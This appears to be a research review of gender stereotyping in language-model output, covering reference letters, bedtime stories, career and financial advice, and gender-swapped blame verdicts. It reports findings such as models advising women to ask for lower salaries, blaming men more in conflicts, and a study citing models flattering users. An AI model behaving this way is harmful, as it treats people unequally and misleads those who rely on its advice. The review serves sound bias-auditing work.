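The odds that a descriptive word is communal are about three times as high in the women's letters as in the men's. If every word were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.8 to 5.0. The real uncertainty is larger because communal words cluster, with as many as ten in a single effusive letter.

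An odds ratio of 3.0 for communal words shows that the women's letters are warmer, but not whether they also contain fewer words about ability. If both sets contain 200 words about ability, Anna seems as capable as Andrew and nicer to work with. If the women's letters contain only 120, she seems nicer but less capable. The ratio for communal words is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to calculate a separate one for ability.

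The ratio also doesn't show that any single letter is objectionable. If each set has 100 letters with 50 descriptive words each, the average woman's letter has 0.6 communal words and the average man's has 0.2. Many of the women's letters would have none, and an employer would see nothing strange in a single "kind" in one of the others.

### Letters and personas in 2023

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, applied this method to reference letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, both now obsolete. They first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from only a name, gender, age and occupation. For each kind of word, they divided its odds of appearing in letters for men by its odds in letters for women, so a ratio below 1 means it was more common in letters for women. The ratio was 0.91 for communal words, 1.18 for agentic words and 1.08 for words about ability.

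Inverting the communal ratio to match the example above gives about 1.1, far below 3.0. With so few letters, Wan and colleagues did not test whether these ratios could be due to chance.

The main test in "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model" used Wikipedia biographies with the names and genders swapped, so that a man and a woman could have the same career. It included 6,028 reference letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. Both models wrote a higher share of agentic sentences in letters for men. ChatGPT described one woman as "great to work with" and a man with the same biography as "a standout in the industry".

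The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 10.47 for ChatGPT), but a t-value grows with the number of letters, so it doesn't show by itself how large the difference is. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men, the difference was about 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen letter about a man would then be more agentic than one about a woman roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

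ChatGPT's letters about men also had more positive sentences, so women's letters were less agentic without being more favourable overall. Wan and colleagues used another program to find sentences that the biography did not support. The bias was stronger in these invented sentences, which in women's letters were less agentic than the letters as a whole. One weakness is that ChatGPT wrote the examples used to train the agency classifier, so the results partly reflect what ChatGPT treats as agentic language.

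Word lists can only find stereotypes that someone thought to include. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, avoided this problem by asking models for personas, short portraits of imagined people from particular groups. They then searched for the words that best distinguished each "marked" group from the group usually treated as the default, which for gender is men. This method can find flattering stereotypes that nobody expected, but it also finds harmless words like "mother", so a person still has to interpret the results.

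The personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than did the portraits people wrote in response to the same prompts. The human portraits came from an earlier study of racial stereotypes, so the comparison is better evidence about race than about gender.

### What newer models write

Nobody appears to have repeated Wan and colleagues' letter study exactly with current models, so any trend must be inferred from studies that used different tasks and measures.

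The largest recent study, *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), asked 16 models for short bedtime stories to tell a daughter or a son. The prompts varied the family's country of origin (35 countries) and the storyteller (12 roles, from grandmother to family doctor). The study collected 62,873 usable stories and counted how often words from published lists appeared in them. The table gives matches per 1,000 words, and its last column adjusts for model, country and storyteller.

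| Type of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communal | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Sociable | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Able | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertive | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Morally good | 30.7 | 31.2 | +1.7% |

In a story of 150 words, the difference in communal words is half a word. That is too small for a parent to notice, but it appeared for every storyteller and every country when the researchers pooled the models' results. All 15 models with enough usable stories shifted toward agentic words for sons, although the shift in Mistral 7B, a 2024 model, was small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, had the largest shift. Its ratio of agentic to communal words was about 49% higher in stories for sons, compared with 16% across all the models.

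Two models can have similar overall shifts for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used fewer communal words in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, but about as many agentic words. Gemma 3 12B used more agentic words in stories for sons and about as many communal words.

Complementary gender differentiation also includes the belief that women are morally purer, but the stories fit this part of the theory less well. Words for moral goodness were slightly more common in stories for sons. Words for moral badness were also more common in stories for sons, by 19%, perhaps because those stories have more villains. The ratio of good to bad words was therefore still higher in stories for daughters.

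Counts based on word lists also do not always match how readers judge the characters, a problem that applies to most studies of this kind. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed with one another. Their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for warmth (a rank correlation of 0.67), but hardly for agency (0.25) and not at all for ability (0.04). Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their results as differences in vocabulary, which may not reflect what the characters do. One of OpenAI's GPT models was not a good substitute for the annotators, because it agreed poorly with them (a kappa between 0.18 and 0.36).

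A story's plot can carry a stereotype without using any of the words on a researcher's list. *The hidden bias in AI narratives* (2026), from the South African news site Daily Maverick, describes a pair of ChatGPT stories. The girl's story ends in the warmth of home, while the boy lies in bed imagining himself as an engineer who will one day run his own company. Two hand-picked stories don't show how often this happens, but a word count could easily miss the difference between them.

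Professional documents show less difference. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured the share of agentic sentences, much as Wan and colleagues did, in 400 model-written essays about men and 400 about women. With neutral prompts, the averages were 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations that could be due to chance. When the prompts contained gendered cues, the women's average fell to 0.288 and the men's rose slightly to 0.631, apparently because the model had learned the stereotype and used it when cued.

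*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by models. A résumé lists jobs and qualifications, so it leaves less room than a reference letter for remarks about character. The essay and résumé results may reflect progress since 2023, or these tasks may bring out the stereotype less.

Models also differ in how they assign gender to stereotyped writing. Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten recent models sentences in the style of a young child, on topics such as dolls, action figures, being caring or being tough, and asked each model to imagine the writer. Older GPT models had often attributed "masculine" sentences to girls but seldom "feminine" ones to boys. GPT-5.5 no longer showed that imbalance and departed little from the stereotype in either direction. Mistral Small 4 still attributed masculine sentences to girls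 more often than feminine ones to boys, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite.

The roles that models give women in stories have changed more than the way models describe them. Spillner, in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, found that ChatGPT made almost all characters in traditionally female jobs women, but often made doctors women too. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), another study of stories about occupations, found more female characters but the same stereotypes. For example, a model can write about many female surgeons and still present each one as notable for her kindness.

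Language models rarely make characters female in stories about animals. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined such stories from six models. ScienceAlert's *Virtually absent AI models practically erase female characters from kids stories* reports that even Claude, which wrote the most female characters, made only 4% of its characters female. Gemini and GPT-5.1 made over 60% of theirs male. People given the same prompts wrote more female characters. Stories with few female characters give a model few chances to describe women in a sexist way, so a low count of sexist descriptions in them is little evidence that the model describes women fairly.

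### Different advice for women

Advice can put a woman in a narrower role without describing her. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) had four leading models advise male and female job candidates on negotiating an offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to women. They also gave higher priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women, and to pay, mobility and promotion when advising men. These differences closely matched what people in a separate survey associated with the roles of caregiver and breadwinner.

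Flexible hours are worth having, and a woman advised to seek them along with a lower salary might find the advice considerate. But candidates rarely get more than they ask for, so the lower salary target can cost her money. A count of communal words would not capture any of this.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar pattern in degree recommendations from Llama and Gemma models, which steered men toward engineering and women toward social policy. Women still received many social policy suggestions when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background. This is a clearer failure than the negotiation advice because the student's gender affected the recommendations even when the prompt included specific information about her.

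*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models gave women in India more cautious advice about money than they gave men. In one pair of answers, the model told the man to look for a bank with a good interest rate and the woman to use a local bank or post office. Not all the published examples fit this pattern. In another pair, the model suggested a mutual fund to the woman and a basic savings plan to the man.

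Paired prompts change only the gender, but men and women may also ask different questions. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) separated the two effects by taking prompts written by real men and women and labelling them male or female regardless of who had written them. Women received advice to hold less in diversified shares, mostly because of what they had written rather than the label.

This part of the gap may be harmless, since a good adviser responds to what someone writes, or it may be a subtler form of bias. *It's How You Ask* (2026) notes that women use more hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think", and a model could treat a polite hedge as a sign of low confidence or fear of risk. Researchers could test this by removing only the hedges from questions written by women and checking whether the advice becomes bolder.

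### Exaggerated compared with what?

All the comparisons so far count any difference between women and men as a sign of bias. This is reasonable when two candidates have the same biography, but less clearly so when a model is given only a person's gender, because men and women differ on average in how they describe their own personalities. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that a census can show whether a model exaggerates the share of carpenters who are men, but no census covers character traits.

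In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on a standard 100-item personality questionnaire in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. They ran each combination of model, language and sex 400 times and randomised what the numbers on the scale meant, so that any preference for a familiar number wouldn't consistently skew the ratings.

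The largest differences were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. This trait is relevant to benevolent sexism because a fearful, dependent person seems to need protection, and a sentimental one seems tender. The table shows how much higher the models rated women than men on emotionality, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The first row shows the difference between women's and men's self-ratings in surveys.

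| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

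Gemini's 0.81 in English is a strong stereotype when judged against equality, but slightly understates the difference in Americans' self-ratings. In Korean, 0.81 would be about twice the difference between Korean women and men. Claude's 2.04 in Korean is five times that difference, an exaggeration by either standard. The three models developed mainly for East Asian users mostly show smaller differences than people do, which looks fair when judged against equality but inaccurate when judged against self-ratings.

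The human figures don't justify judging an individual by the average for their sex. With a difference of 0.98, a randomly chosen American man would still rate himself as more emotional than a randomly chosen woman rates herself about a quarter of the time. A manager who has just hired someone has better evidence about that person than their sex.

The factor of five also needs careful interpretation. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, which is measured across individuals for people but across repeated answers about the same imaginary candidate for a model. Suppose women average 3.5 and men 3.0 in a survey using a five-point scale, with a spread of 0.5. This gives a d of 1. A model that rated women 3.4 and men 3.2 would have a d of 2 if the spread of its answers were only 0.1, even though it described the sexes as more alike. Choi and colleagues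 report that other formulas gave the same general pattern, but a comparison of the average ratings would be easier to interpret.

They also acknowledge that rating yourself is different from rating a stranger. To find out whether models stereotype more than people, researchers would need people to rate Candidate A too. Comparing models' free text with human writing comes closer to that test, and in those comparisons the models tend to stereotype more. According to Lee, *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck compared ChatGPT's ratings, stories and images with human-generated content and found that ChatGPT's output showed stronger gender stereotypes of warmth and competence.

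The right baseline depends on the use. A novelist may want a model that reflects how people are, to make characters believable, whereas an employer who wants a fair job reference needs one that ignores gender. A model that matches human writing will also reproduce human prejudice, so being no more prejudiced than human writers is a low standard for a model that writes references.

### Is warmth a slight?

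One objection to counting communal words is that warmth is a merit. Most people would rather work with someone kind, and kindness is part of the job for a nurse, a teacher or a decent manager. If a model calls Anna kind more often than Andrew, the difference may be unfair to Andrew. In GPT-4.1's bedtime stories, for example, the stories for sons had less warmth than those for daughters and about as much agency.

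The objection is correct that communal words alone don't make a text benevolently sexist. The text must also imply that women are weaker or suited to narrower roles, and extra warmth implies neither. It would be a mistake to close the gap by making a model's reference letters for women colder, when making its letters for men warmer would also close it and do everyone some good.

Favourable words may still demean, despite this objection. A reference has limited space and an employer reads it to learn who can do the job, so a sentence about Anna's sweet nature may replace one about the bridge she built. Wan and colleagues cite research on human-written letters in which agentic descriptions made candidates seem more hirable than communal ones. In their own data, letters for women were less agentic and less positive than letters for men, so the warmth did not make them more favourable overall.

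Researchers can count concrete achievements to check whether warm language about women adds to mentions of their accomplishments or replaces them. If a biography lists six achievements, and the letters mention four on average for women and five for men, the letters leave out more of the women's achievements, however pleasant the adjectives. This count also avoids arguments over whether a word like "dedicated" is communal or agentic.

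### No audit covers all three components

Most of these studies measure one component of benevolent sexism, complementary gender differentiation. The studies of advice come close to measuring protective paternalism, but they mostly record which role the advice assumes. No published audit appears to label ordinary model output for all three components or to measure how often models' love stories portray a man as incomplete without a woman.

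The nearest attempt is an undergraduate research project, *A Future Only "Generated" for Some* (Fang, 2025). Fang gave four models a long sexism questionnaire and found that three of them rejected hostile statements more firmly than benevolent ones. GPT-4o averaged 6.47 out of 7 for rejecting hostile sexism and 4.73 for rejecting benevolent sexism. Fang then turned questionnaire statements into story prompts that didn't mention gender. Three of these prompts were based on statements from the benevolent half of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI), covering protection, purity and a man's need for a woman's love. In the purity prompt, two people in a small town compete for an award for moral strength, and the model decides who they are.

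Fang read 250 of these stories, listed the stereotypes in them, and wrote 30 new prompts to test for each one. Five models produced 750 stories, and a different model judged whether each story fitted the stereotype. The report's headline figure is that 57% did, but this can't be right, because all five models average higher than that in its own table, with a mean of 68%.

Even 68% is less dramatic than it sounds, because half of the stories would fit the stereotype if each had one man and one woman in contrasting roles and the model assigned those roles at random. The model averages are close to chance for stories about relationships (54%) but well above it for stories about morality (82%). The judging model was also told which stereotype to look for, and no person checked its judgments, so the morality result is worth investigating further but is not yet a reliable estimate.

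*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* prompts a model to identify each of the three components of benevolent sexism, though only in political speeches. A better audit of chatbots could use the same labels, but it would need a task suited to each component, such as career advice for protective paternalism, reference letters for complementary gender differentiation, and love stories for heterosexual intimacy.

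People could read enough of the output to compare the rates for women and men. Distinguishing a rate of 5% in replies about women from 2% in replies about men takes roughly 600 replies about each, or 3,600 for all three tasks. At a minute per reply, each annotator would need 60 hours.

The love stories need a different comparison, because most of them contain both a man and a woman. Annotators could record who gives up a job, a home or a plan for the other, and whether the narrator treats the sacrifice as worth making. If Elena gives up her practice for Tomas in 60 of 100 stories and he gives up his boatyard for her in ten, the woman makes the sacrifice six times as often, a difference that a list of warm words would not reveal.

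## Measuring protectiveness by changing the gender in a case

Protectiveness can affect a model's decisions as well as how it describes people. A verdict may contain no warm words to count, so researchers can look for protectiveness by comparing a model's verdicts on counterfactual pairs, which are versions of a case that differ only in a person's gender.

Sharma and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of this kind. In one case, three of four models blamed a man for refusing to move near his girlfriend's university, but not when the girlfriend was changed to a boyfriend. The study used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was at fault. Each post involved one other person, and at least 70% of the votes had gone to the winning verdict.

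GPT-4o produced four versions of each post, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other person. Four models then judged every version: GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 32B, and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ("DeepSeek" below). All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Two ways to favour a woman

Suppose Sam reads Alex's messages without asking. If a model blames Sam as a man but excuses Sam as a woman, it is treating the person it judges more leniently because she is a woman. If it excuses Sam when Alex is a man but blames Sam when Alex is a woman, it is judging the same conduct more harshly because it affects a woman. Sharma and colleagues count both changes as favouring women. However, the second favours only Alex, and Sam, who is blamed, may also be a woman.

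Each post allows two comparisons of each kind, or about 45,000 in total for each model. The verdict changed in between 5.2% (Llama) and 19.1% (Qwen) of them. For GPT-5 mini, it changed in 4,828 of 45,065 comparisons. Of these changes, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 did not, so 73% went in women's favour. The net shift is much smaller:

(3,502 − 1,326) ÷ 45,065 ≈ 4.8%

Many of the 4,828 changes probably had nothing to do with gender. When Sharma and colleagues ran 150 posts five times each, GPT-5 mini matched its own most common verdict 90% to 93% of the time. Two runs on an identical post would therefore disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time, which is about as often as changing a gender changed the verdict, or more often. Random changes should fall equally in both directions, so they can't explain the surplus of 2,176 in women's favour. But they pull the 73% toward 50%, so the net shift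 is more reliable.

The table separates the two kinds of favour. The net shifts are in percentage points, and the last column shows how much the odds of blame rise when the other person becomes a woman.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Net shift when the poster becomes a woman | Net shift when the other person becomes a woman | Odds of blame multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
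| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 1.6 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 70B | 5.2% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 1.1 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

In every model, the other person's gender mattered more than the poster's, although the models had to judge only the poster.

The odds come from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how each person's gender changes the odds of blame and tests whether a particular combination of genders has an extra effect. The regression gives each post its own baseline odds because some conduct is worse than others. Making the poster a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, and making the other person a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2.

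Changing the other person from a man to a woman raised the odds that GPT-5 mini would blame the male poster in a given post ninefold, but it raised the share of posts in which the model blamed him only from 14% to 23%. The overall change is modest because most posts are clear-cut. A 0.1% chance of blame would rise only to 0.9%, while a 30% chance in a borderline post would rise to 80%. The odds ratios are also a poor way to rank the models. Qwen has the smallest ratio but the largest net shift because it treated far more posts as borderline.

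### How the models rated the other person

To find out what accompanied the harsher verdicts, Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other person from 1 to 10 on seven questions, using about 1,700 of the posts. When a woman replaced a man who had behaved the same way, all four models rated her as more vulnerable, more harmed, more in need of protection and more deserving of sympathy. They also rated her as more reasonable, less responsible for the conflict and less in control of it. The average differences were small, between about 0.15 and 0.6 points.

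The researchers then tested whether the verdict was more likely to shift toward blame when a rating changed more. The most consistent links were with sympathy, reasonableness and harm. In GPT-5 mini's verdicts on male posters, for example, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the other person's rated reasonableness went with 62% higher odds of a shift to blame, compared with 22% for her rated need for protection. Need for protection was also linked to the verdicts in Qwen, but not reliably in Llama or DeepSeek.

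The ratings came from a separate request, so they don't show that a model blamed the poster *because* it rated the woman as vulnerable or reasonable. A general tendency to side with women could have produced both the rating and the verdict.

The extra blame for affecting a woman also varied with the type of conflict. After adjustment for overlapping topics, it was 1.1 to 4.4 points larger in conflicts about communication, 1.3 to 3.3 points larger in those about relationships, and 1.9 to 5.3 points smaller in family conflicts. In GPT-5 mini and Qwen, it was also 5 to 8 points larger in conflicts about marriage or housework.

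### Is this protective paternalism?

Some of the ratings fit protective paternalism well, since the models rated the same person as more vulnerable and less in control when the case described a woman. *Automate or Assist?* (2024), a study of language in American murder trials, describes "chivalry theory", a similar explanation for women's lighter sentences.

But a belief about what men owe women should lead a model to blame a man more often than a woman for upsetting a woman, and the blame rates don't show this difference.

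| Model | Man in conflict with a man | Man in conflict with a woman | Woman in conflict with a man | Woman in conflict with a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

GPT-5 mini assigned men nine more points of blame, and women eight more, when the other person was a woman. The regression found no significant extra effect from any combination of genders in any model. These results are still consistent with a weaker version of the idea, in which the model itself acts as the protector and blames anyone who upsets a woman.

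Two other results are hard to explain with that version. The models rated women as more *reasonable*, which credits their judgement and doesn't imply weakness. And a protective model should react most strongly when a woman might get hurt. But in the 437 posts about safety, no model showed a significant increase, and three of the four estimates were slightly negative.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that protective attitudes may contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it, which seems right. "Protectiveness" describes the verdicts fairly, but the evidence fits a general habit of siding with women (the women-are-wonderful effect) at least as well as it fits a belief that women are weak.

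### Realistic beliefs about risk and power

A defender of the models could argue that the same act is sometimes worse when it affects a woman. A man is probably stronger than his girlfriend, and women suffer more partner violence, so a man who blocks a doorway during an argument may frighten a girlfriend more than a boyfriend. A moral judgment of the act should take this difference into account.

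This defence works for some posts, but it predicts that men would get more of the extra blame than women, because a woman who blocks another woman's way has no such advantage. Men and women got almost the same amount. The defence also doesn't apply to the university case, where the narrator's worries about rent and debt threatened nobody.

The results for housework suggest another version. A model may have learned that women usually do more of it and so judge a partner who leaves the dishes to a woman more harshly. That assumption is reasonable only if the post doesn't say how the couple share the work. Researchers could test both versions by adding a sentence that states the relevant fact, for example that the two people are equally strong or split the chores evenly, and checking whether the gap closes.

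### Rewriting errors and same-sex couples

GPT-4o's rewriting could have changed more than gender. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the posts 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence. In an audit of 50 rewrites, the text gave the intended gender for the poster in 92% of cases and for the other person in all of them. Such errors mostly make a real difference look smaller, so they may have slightly reduced the measured effect of the poster's gender, but they are too rare to explain why the effect of the other person's gender was several times larger.

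Such an audit would miss some problems. GPT-4o had instructions to change the gender of a poster's partner along with the poster's, and to transfer a pregnancy to whichever character could carry it, so some versions differ in more than one person's gender. A rewrite can also be accurate but odd. If a sister who cries over a remark about her dress becomes a brother who cries over a remark about his suit, a model may respond to him less sympathetically because the behaviour is unusual for a man. That response would still reflect a gender stereotype, but it would have little to do with protecting women.

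Changing one person's gender in a romantic post also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one, or the reverse. This could affect the results, because 51% to 60% of the posts in which the verdict shifted to blame when the other person became a woman involved romantic partners. But blame rose both when a man's boyfriend became a girlfriend and when a woman's boyfriend did, so the type of couple can't be the main cause. If models simply blamed people more in mixed-sex couples, replacing a woman's boyfriend with a girlfriend would have reduced the blame.

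Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not romantic. The odds of blame were still higher in all four models when the other person was a woman, but the effect was smaller, with odds ratios from about 2.1 for Qwen to 4.2 for Llama. Leniency toward women posters remained significant in three models and narrowly missed significance in Qwen. The effect therefore extends to friends, relatives and colleagues, though romantic posts contribute a good deal to the main results.

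### Posts that people had condemned

Forum users had voted against the poster more often in the posts where a model blamed the poster only if the other person was a woman. For Llama, they had faulted the poster in 44% of these posts, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 33% and 17%. The harsher verdict may therefore often have been correct, and the model's mistake may have been to excuse the same conduct toward a man.

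This is plausible for some posts, because Llama and DeepSeek blamed far fewer posters than the forum did. But GPT-5 mini's changes in the opposite direction, where a woman's presence removed blame, also involved many posts that people had condemned (36%). More likely, these posts were close calls, where a model's verdict can change for almost any reason. People had also excused the poster in more than half of the posts where Llama shifted to blame.

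The models give a man less support than a woman for the same complaint. Sharma and colleagues had no version of the posts with the genders removed, so they couldn't tell whether the models add blame when a woman is affected or withhold it when a man is. The forum's votes don't show which verdict was right either, because people voted only on the original version of each post.

### What models could have learned from the forum

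Models learn from online text, including Reddit, so the tendency could have come from people. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, examined 33,421 posts from the same forum. Male posters' odds of being blamed were 2.2 times those of female posters. To test whether this was bias, they used language models to match men's and women's posts that told similar stories.

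Most of the gap disappeared among matched pairs that human raters confirmed were similar. Men received blame only three percentage points more often in those pairs, which could easily be due to chance. Betti and colleagues suggest that men post about more questionable conduct, while women more often seek support. The main exception was stories about friendship and relationships, where men still got more blame. The margin of error for the similar pairs ran from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, so the study can't rule out a bias as large as the models'.

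A model could have learned a biased rule even from unbiased voters. If men who write about girlfriends are more often in the wrong, a model can learn to associate the word "girlfriend" with blame and then blame a man who did nothing wrong. Consistent with this, *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, reports that models wrongly excused posters with boyfriends or husbands more often than those with girlfriends or wives. Its authors suspect that the models rely too heavily on such words.

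The voters may also have been biased, though not for paternalistic reasons. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) analysed 126,716 comments by people whose gender and age they could establish. Commenters were 3.2 points more likely to excuse a poster of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the poster's conflict was with someone of a different gender and about zero when it was with someone of the same gender, so people seem to side with their own gender in conflicts between men and women.

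About 81% of the comments came from women. If men and women are equally loyal to their own gender, that imbalance alone would make the forum kinder to women:

(0.81 − 0.19) × 5.4 ≈ 3.3 points

The models' own gaps between men in conflict with women and women in conflict with men were 4 to 10 points. Commenters' loyalty to their own gender could account for much of the gap in DeepSeek and Llama, but only about a third of it in GPT-5 mini and Qwen. It can't explain why all four models blamed women in conflict with women more than men in conflict with men, because in those posts a commenter shares a gender with both people or with neither. The comparison is rough because Hou and colleagues could not randomly assign commenters to posts.

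### Moral dilemmas

Older evidence of protectiveness comes from extreme questions. For *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 every time when the victim was a woman, but its answers averaged 3.34 when the victim was a man. Its answers averaged 3.61 for sacrificing one person's life, so it rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than killing someone.

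The gap was also large for abuse (1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man) but small and not significant for torture. When asked directly to rank these acts by how wrong they were, GPT-4 did not distinguish between male and female victims. Fulgu and Capraro concluded that the bias came from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. They argued that a general reluctance to hurt women, learned from ordinary text, would have affected torture as well, whereas fine-tuning had concentrated on the kinds of violence that feature in debates about gender equality.

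Another explanation is that "abuse a woman" suggests sexual or domestic violence more strongly than "abuse a man", so the two questions may not describe the same act. A more detailed dilemma avoids this problem by describing a bomb disposal expert who can save a city only by kidnapping an innocent person and inducing extreme stress through physical violence. GPT-4 gave an average of 6.40 when Amanda did this to Adam, but 1.75 when Andrew did it to Anna. The gender of the person using violence mattered as well as the victim's. This pattern fits a rule about how men should treat women more closely than the Reddit verdicts do.

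In 2026, Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the questions about abuse and torture with ten newer models. Six rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman, but the gap varied greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7.00 for abusing a man, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 4.79 and 5.06. Some models also refused to answer, including Fable 5, which declined 16 of 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man.

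These results only partly support the explanation based on fine-tuning. Across the ten models, the average gap was larger for abuse (2.1 points) than for torture (0.8). But GPT-5.5 had a gap of more than four points for both, and Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture. Bolzoni and Capraro also cite a study in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, so the models could have learned a similar tendency from ordinary text. Each result comes from asking one short question about an impossible situation many times, so it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real quarrel.

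### Everyday misconduct in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Reddit study with current models. The closest study is *Harsher on Male?*, for which Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios. In each one, the user admits to clear misconduct, such as spending shared money without asking, and asks whether it was reasonable. Each scenario had a male and a female version. Ten models replied, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also scored all the replies, including its own, but the gaps between the male and female versions were much the same when GPT-5.4 scored them. Human annotators who checked 200 pairs of replies mostly agreed with Gemini's scores.

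In conflicts between partners, the replies placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90% for men and 68% for women. The replies also gave women more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did. The gap tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, but it didn't disappear.

The scenarios about partners changed both people's genders at once, so they can't separate leniency toward a woman from harsher blame for hurting a woman. In a second set of scenarios, about public conflicts, only the user's gender changed, and the gap in full blame was just six points. That fits the Reddit finding that the other person's gender matters more than the user's, although a dispute with a stranger differs from one with a partner in many other ways.

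### What it costs men and women

The clearest harm to men is that they get less support when they ask for help. In the Reddit cases, GPT-5 mini blames a man who describes a conflict with a woman 23% of the time, compared with 13% for a woman who treated a man the same way.

In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 Reddit posts by people describing a partner's behaviour and created four versions of each, varying the genders of the two partners. One of OpenAI's GPT models identified partner violence in 16.2% of posts when a man mistreated a woman and 12.2% when a woman mistreated a man. For Grok 3, the figures were 19.7% and 16.4%. Llama 4 identified violence about equally often in these two versions, but it flagged an intention to control the victim in 32% of posts when a man mistreated a woman and 22% when a woman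 mistreated a man. The rate was highest, at 40%, when both partners were women.

Prama and colleagues had no expert labels to show which rate was right, but the described behaviour was the same in every version. They also tested Gemini 3, but its published results for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten measures, which suggests a reporting error. GPT and Grok identified violence between two men at least as often as violence by a man against a woman. The two models were therefore less likely to recognise a woman as an abuser, rather than overlooking male victims in general. They might tell a man whose girlfriend hits him that he has an ordinary relationship problem.

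The pattern can also harm women. A woman who asks GPT-5 mini about a conflict with her sister, a female friend or a girlfriend is more likely to be blamed (21%) than if the conflict were with a man (13%). A woman who has treated her partner unfairly may also lose the chance to apologise if she is told she did nothing wrong.

The kinder explanations may also be patronising. Suppose Anna and Andrew have each emptied a joint savings account. If a model's reply to Andrew is that he betrayed his partner's trust, and its reply to Anna is that she must have been feeling insecure, the replies treat only Andrew as fully responsible for his choices. Implying that a woman has less control over what she does is closer to benevolent sexism than the verdict itself is. Si and colleagues counted sympathetic and explanatory language but did not test whether readers draw that inference.

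A protective model might also steer women away from ambitious choices. Born and colleagues found that models advised women to seek lower salaries and give more weight to caregiving, but they did not test how those models assign blame. Giving the same models both tasks would show whether the ones most protective of women in a quarrel also give women the most cautious career advice.

### Possible remedies

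None of these studies tests a remedy, but some include changes that might have helped. Using 766 of the posts, Sharma and colleagues told three of the models to answer as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 countries. For each model, making the other person a woman still increased the blame in all 57 combinations. Si and colleagues tested several Qwen models and found that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the gap, and that training to follow instructions often increased the harsher language toward men.

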